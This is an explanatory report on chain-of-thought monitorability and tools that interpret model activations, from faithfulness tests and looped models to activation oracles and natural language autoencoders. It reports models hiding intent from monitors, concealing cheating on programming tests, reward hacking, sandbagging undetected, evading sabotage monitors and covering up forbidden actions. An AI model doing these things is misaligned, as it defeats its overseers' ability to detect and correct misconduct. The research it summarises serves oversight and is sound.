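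A chain of thought is unfaithful when it leaves out what produced the answer. Ferreira and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models relied on a leaked answer or a user's opinion without mentioning it. A chain of thought that omits a great deal can still be worth monitoring, as long as it reveals what the monitor is looking for. But a harmless-looking one is weak evidence that the model is behaving well, especially when the task is easy enough for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

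Common measures of readability don't show whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A clear and complete derivation would score well on both even if the model wrote it to justify an answer it took from a hint. Testing whether the reasoning mattered requires altering it and seeing whether the answer changes, which Korbak and colleagues list among the tests they would like to see.

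### More loops, and more capable models

Looped models allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can change the number of loops without changing the weights. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops on eight tasks. In five of the tasks, the prompt included the right answer, presented as a user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that should affect the answer. The researchers also ran versions in which they told the model to hide its use of this cue.

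They asked a monitor whether the reasoning attributed the answer to the cue, and compared its verdicts with how much the cue had helped:

R = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁, score = min(1, F / R)

P₁ and P₀ are the shares of correct answers with and without the cue, so R estimates the share of successes that depended on the cue. F is the share of successes that the monitor attributed to the cue. If a model gets all four attempts right with the cue and one out of four without it, R is 0.75. If the monitor attributes two of the four successes to the cue, F is 0.5 and the score is 0.67.

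For the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the scores on three tasks fell sharply when the prompt told it to conceal the cue:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable. Changes in accuracy didn't explain the falls. In some examples, the model with more loops treated the user's guess as an independent check on its own work, or left it out. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no general difference, but those models also differed in training data and many other ways.

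This is modest evidence that extra loops make hiding easier. The logic task had only 50 questions, and the models run four loops by default, so running eight may be unusual. Concealing something on request also requires following instructions, and the extra loops may simply have made the models better at that.

Until recently, large models were bad at this kind of concealment. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, published in March 2026, describes a test in which models had to solve a problem while obeying a rule about their reasoning, such as thinking about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* called this limitation reassuring because a model that can't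 control its reasoning can't easily censor it.

Later results were less reassuring. According to Forkast, OpenAI's figure for models' ability to control their reasoning was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The March study had also found that more reinforcement learning made models worse at this. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning can make them better at it, as can training on text that models wrote.

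The same study found that models can do more without written reasoning when their base model, which has only been trained to predict text, has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some architecture changes also increase what models can do without written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026) uses a wider collection of evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* to argue that models consistently become more able to work without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text.

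This weakens the case for written reasoning as a design measure. In the key puzzle, the model had to write down two names because each layer could follow only one step. If training enables each layer to follow three steps, the model can follow the whole chain in a single pass and leave its written reasoning empty, even though the architecture is unchanged.

### The price of reasoning that others can check

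In 2024, shortly before it released its first reasoning model, OpenAI published *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found that training a model only to get grade-school maths answers right made its written solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

The researchers then trained models through a game. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards in a helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in a deceptive role for incorrect solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone, a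 loss the researchers called a legibility tax. The training also made the deceptive prover better at misleading people, who became worse at spotting the errors in its solutions.

Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer and leave the reasoning alone, so that the model uses it to work through the problem rather than to present well. Training against a monitor can make the reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" made models hide their intent and didn't stop most of the misbehaviour. However, every token of reasoning takes computing power, which gives developers a reason to shorten the text rather than leave it alone.

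Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to repair reasoning without showing it to a monitor during training. Their method rewards reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output. For each prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. A chain z with output o earns

r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)]

Here |o| is the output's length in tokens, p(o | x, z) is the output's probability after that chain, and p̄ is its average probability after all the chains for the same prompt. Suppose there are two chains, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the answer is equally likely after both chains, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning doesn't help predict the answer.

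A model could game this reward by inventing a code, such as opening with "Good question" whenever it is about to cheat. The method therefore also penalises changes in what the model does after a given chain of thought. The training concentrates on the least informative chains because a monitor is most likely to miss those.

In one experiment, the researchers shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B by rewarding brevity. On a set of difficult science questions, the reasoning's score for legibility and coverage, which runs from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Their method regained 56.3% of this loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it regained only 23.6% of the loss. Because the initial loss was small, the experiment is better evidence that the method can make fine adjustments than that it can repair badly damaged text.

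A second, harsher experiment began with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide this from a monitor, which caught only 1.4% of its cheating. After the new training, the monitor still missed most of the cheating but caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model just for writing more raised detection to only 3.9%, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

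The reward also has a gap, because reasoning that consisted only of the answer would predict the output very well without explaining it. Anwar and colleagues report more faithful reasoning alongside their gains, but the objective doesn't require it.

### What the laboratories do now

OpenAI has published the most about its own practice. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, it has reaffirmed a commitment not to optimise its leading models' reasoning directly, even to make it shorter or more readable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say OpenAI already uses this kind of monitoring to detect reward hacking, and they released most of the datasets from its tests. In these tests, described in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a monitor's score is the share of misbehaviour it catches multiplied by the share of good behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches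 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

GPT-6 Astra raised concerns about whether AI companies would keep to this approach. Shortly before its release, The Information reported that part of the model was looped. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, since competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

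Pachocki's figure is relevant because depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row. It doesn't settle the matter, though, since the November results suggest that newer models do more with each step. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that it did. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a monitor was more likely to miss any violations. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The testers found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Overall, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol.

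Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was one of the researchers who had asked developers in 2025 to report such changes. OpenAI reported the decline at launch and released the model anyway. It monitors Astra's full activity, including its chains of thought, whenever the model uses tools inside the company, and has extended a similar system to customers' use of tools.

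Other laboratories have followed at least the advice about reporting. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the subject in their system cards. By December 2026, according to draganover, both OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to move beyond this kind of monitoring. OpenAI still calls preserving such monitoring a core goal, but says that Astra's results show the need for ways to audit models without relying on what they write, which could include tools that translate their internal activity into text.

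## Tools built to interpret a system

Auditors can examine a model without relying on what it writes by leaving the model as it is and building an interpreter for it. The best-known early interpreters, LIME and SHAP, change the model's inputs and compare the outputs, without looking inside the model.

### A simple model of one decision

In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME, which explains a model's decisions one at a time. It makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving copies closer to the original more influence on the fit. People then read the weighted sum instead of the model.

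Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 1, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.5. The first row of the table describes the real applicant, and the other rows describe altered copies.

| Income | Card debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £10,000 | 0.40 |
| £32,000 | £10,000 | 0.48 |
| £28,000 | £10,000 | 0.32 |
| £30,000 | £8,000 | 0.54 |
| £30,000 | £12,000 | 0.22 |

If the original has a weight of 1 and each copy a weight of 0.5, the best fit, in thousands of pounds, is

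score ≈ 0.39 + 0.04 × (income − 30) − 0.08 × (debt − 10)

So £1,000 less debt appears to help twice as much as £1,000 more income. But this depends on how far the copies are from the original. Suppose the program changes each figure by £8,000 instead of £2,000, and the model gives 0.80 for the higher income, 0.08 for the lower income, 0.58 for the lower debt and 0.02 for the higher debt. The income weight is now 0.72/16 = 0.045 and the debt weight is −0.56/16 = −0.035, so income appears to matter more, though both calculations are correct. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs with the same settings can give different results.

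Some altered copies of an applicant's record will be unlike anyone in the training data, such as one for a person who earns £22,000 a year and pays £25,000 on a mortgage. The model's scores for these copies may be arbitrary, but they still help determine the explanation. Someone could also build a model that recognises the artificial cases and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The tool would then report a harmless rule.

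SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, takes the difference between one applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the features. If the average is 0.60, for example, an applicant's income alone might lower it to 0.50, her debt alone to 0.45, and both together to 0.40. Income lowers the score by 0.10 if counted first and by 0.05 if counted after debt, so SHAP assigns it the average, −0.075. Debt gets −0.125, and the two add up to the full difference of −0.20. However, common versions of SHAP calculate the score for "income alone" by filling in other people's debts, which can create applicants who could not exist. The shares also don't tell the applicant what would happen if she paid off a debt.

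### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe reads a network's activations instead of its inputs. It is often just a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, p is the probability that a concept is present, and training on labelled examples sets w and b. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a rich catalogue of what networks' activations contain, such as parts of speech and sentence length.

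But a network may contain a sentence's length without ever using it. Researchers can test this by removing the probe's direction from the activations. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (v·h) × v

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the network's answers stay the same, they didn't depend on that direction. If they change, the direction mattered, though perhaps because of something else stored along it.

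An alarm doesn't always need this test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. The signal can be useful whether or not it causes the cheating, as long as it keeps appearing when the model cheats. Information that a model doesn't use can also matter. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity instead of removing it.

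Probes find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It is a small second network that turns activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = max(0, A h + a), ĥ = B f + b

Training sets the tables A and B and the lists a and b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

A sparse autoencoder is trained to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the features. A person or a language model then names each feature from the passages that activate it most. By mid-2024, researchers had done this for models with billions of parameters.

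The features have turned out to be less dependable than researchers hoped. Barez and colleagues note that some never activate, some are duplicates, and some change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Madsen and colleagues add that a feature can help to rebuild an activation without causing anything the model does. Cammarata objects to the whole approach because it studies a second model instead of the original. If ordinary neurons are as readable as he believes, researchers don't need the second model.

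### Language models that read activations

*LatentQA* (Pan et al., 2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in sentences, whereas a probe outputs a number and an autoencoder outputs a list. Training data was hard to find because nobody can look at thousands of numbers and write down what they mean. Pan and colleagues instead gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. Because they had chosen the instruction, they already knew the answer to a question about the model's tone.

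Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained interpreters of this kind on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the model it interprets, with a small set of extra trained weights. To ask about three tokens of a film review, a researcher writes a prompt with the layer number, three placeholders and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The program then adds the activations from the review at the placeholders:

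h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, v is the activation from the review, and ‖ ‖ means length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, and adding v = (0, 20) gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Rescaling v lets the oracle handle activations of any size, but it discards the size of v.

The oracle is trained to produce the recorded answer. Its roughly one million examples include questions about hidden instructions, as in Pan and colleagues' work, and yes-or-no questions about texts. In other examples, which need no labels, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 tokens and has to predict the words that came before or after them. Training took 10 hours of one graphics chip's time for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion.

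Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with extra training, some of which had learned to keep a secret. One set of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Another model followed instructions written in a code without ever revealing them. A third group wasn't hiding anything but had learned facts about invented people. The oracle had to identify facts such as a person's favourite food from activations for a prompt containing only that person's name.

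| Test | Oracle correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4%, best earlier tool that reads activations |
| Coded instruction | 59% | 52%, best earlier tool that reads activations |
| Invented people, open models | about 14% | about 5%, same model without oracle training |

These are real improvements, especially because the oracles had never trained on activations from models altered in this way, but the error rates are still high. The oracle named the wrong word about four times in five instead of expressing doubt, which it had not been trained to do. The low score on invented people may be partly due to the models under study. Those models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on reworded yes-or-no questions, so they may not have stored the facts in a form that an oracle could easily read.

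An oracle isn't always the best tool. On one of the three secret-keeping tests (the third concerned a user's gender), researchers did better without access to activations, by having the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". Simple prompting also worked well for detecting made-up facts.

### Getting an oracle to admit doubt

Later work has tried to make the answers more reliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that about half of the released oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. As a partial remedy, it describes asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that recur often enough. If the threshold is 70% and eight out of ten answers are "moon", the researcher keeps "moon". This removes random guesses but not consistent mistakes. Asking the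 oracle how sure it is may not help much, because studies of language models have found that their written confidence reveals almost nothing about whether they are right, even when their activations reveal it.

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, so they may not mention a concept that is present in the activations.

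The training methods are still changing. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the model instead of one. In a quarter of its training examples, it has to predict what the model will write next, either in the answer or in the chain of thought. Such predictions are closer to what an overseer wants to know than the tone of a conversation.

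### Explanations tested by rebuilding the activation

Oracles can train only on questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method without this requirement. It trains two copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers judge a description by how accurately the activation is rebuilt from it.

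They measure accuracy by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished interpreters reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments some verbalizers' writing became garbled while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, with the same kind of penalty that kept Diplodocus close to human play. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly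 worse, so it was mostly relying on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The most persuasive result concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. An oracle would probably not have led them to this idea, because they would have had to think of the right question to ask it.

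Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one test, a formula in the instructions to Opus 4.6 rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the behaviour was fragile and didn't recur in the public version of the model, and a similar edit to the planned rhyme of a poem worked only about half the time.

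Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in a scoring model and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover the cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with the text interpreter could find the cause without searching the training data. A sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying motive, and it didn't reliably help the agents. The interpreter worked only when trained on the right layer. When it was trained on a later one, its descriptions mentioned particular habits but not the motive.

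### How a fluent description can be wrong

The verbalizer is a language model, so it can write a convincing sentence about something that isn't in the text. In one case, given activations from a text on Korean royal records, it wrote that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text never named. The activations had probably conveyed the general subject, and the verbalizer supplied a likely detail. Such a detail may hardly affect the reconstruction, so training may do little to remove it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat during training.

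They checked claims about the input against the text. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

None of this directly tests claims about what the model is thinking, because there is no text to compare them with. The researchers therefore look for independent evidence. For example, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a different method, which traces how features affect the output, showed the same thing.

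It is harder to tell whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a conversation as "aware" if a description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4% (two of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations). The measure fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it moved as expected when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal of being tested. The measure therefore tracks something relevant, but a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model is 20% sure. In a test about blackmail, it showed less awareness than the model's own writing did, because the 50 tokens mostly missed the passage where the suspicion appeared.

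Asking an oracle directly whether the model suspects it is being tested would take fewer resources, but it is a leading question. For the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points.

Designers can also make the interpreter easier to check. Huang and others, at the research organisation Transluce, built a decoder that must answer questions using a short list of learned concepts instead of reading the activation directly. A person can then see which concepts an answer came from. The list is a concept bottleneck, so as with the bottlenecks discussed earlier, a concept's name may not match its contents.

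Anthropic's Jacobian lens produces words instead of sentences. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is poised to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change if each input number rose slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions gives one fixed table per layer, which converts an activation into a list of likely words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that mostly works by leaving out positions that add noise. A fixed table can't add made-up details as a language model can, but it may miss information that the model being studied stores in a more complicated form.

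### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain the whole mechanism of a neural network by breaking it into readable parts. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete explanation has been difficult to achieve, but translating internal activity into text is proving feasible. These translation tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

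The team made this change because written reasoning has become less useful as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, so a monitor that reads only text has less evidence to use. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe.

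Computing requirements limit how widely anyone can use these tools. Training the text interpreter for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the initial training on summaries. The interpreter writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer conversations impractical to cover in full. For each activation, a probe needs only one multiplication per number in w, so it is much better suited to constant monitoring. Developers could run probes on everything and use the text interpreter only on what they flag.

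### Interpreters compared with built-in readability

The main advantage of an interpreter is that it leaves the original model unchanged, so the model loses no accuracy and doesn't need retraining. Using a sparse model instead means training a new one, which takes far more compute. Interpreters are therefore practical for models that people already use. Bridges from sparse to dense models have the same advantage.

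A text interpreter offers a weaker guarantee than a model like Steerling-8B, in which each token's score is exactly the sum of its parts, so a reader knows how removing a concept will change that score. Nothing comparable guarantees that any sentence the interpreter writes is correct. Madsen and colleagues trace this to ordinary training, which doesn't require a model to make its internal variables a valid means of explaining or changing its output. A mistaken description doesn't alter the model's behaviour, so normal use wouldn't reveal the mistake.

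Interpretation tools are useful even for a system designed to be readable, because the design covers only what its designers chose to make readable. Steerling-8B's concept module leaves the transformer below it opaque, and its list of concepts is unlikely to include "a Russian speaker whose prompt someone has translated into English". A text interpreter can describe something that nobody listed in advance, which is what an investigator needs when a model behaves strangely for an unknown reason.

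The exact method is therefore better for confirming a known influence, and the text interpreter is better for suggesting an unknown one. Developers could use both on the same model by training an interpreter on the opaque transformer inside Steerling-8B. When a description mentioned a labelled concept, they could compare it with that concept's activation. They could then learn how often the interpreter is wrong before trusting its other descriptions.
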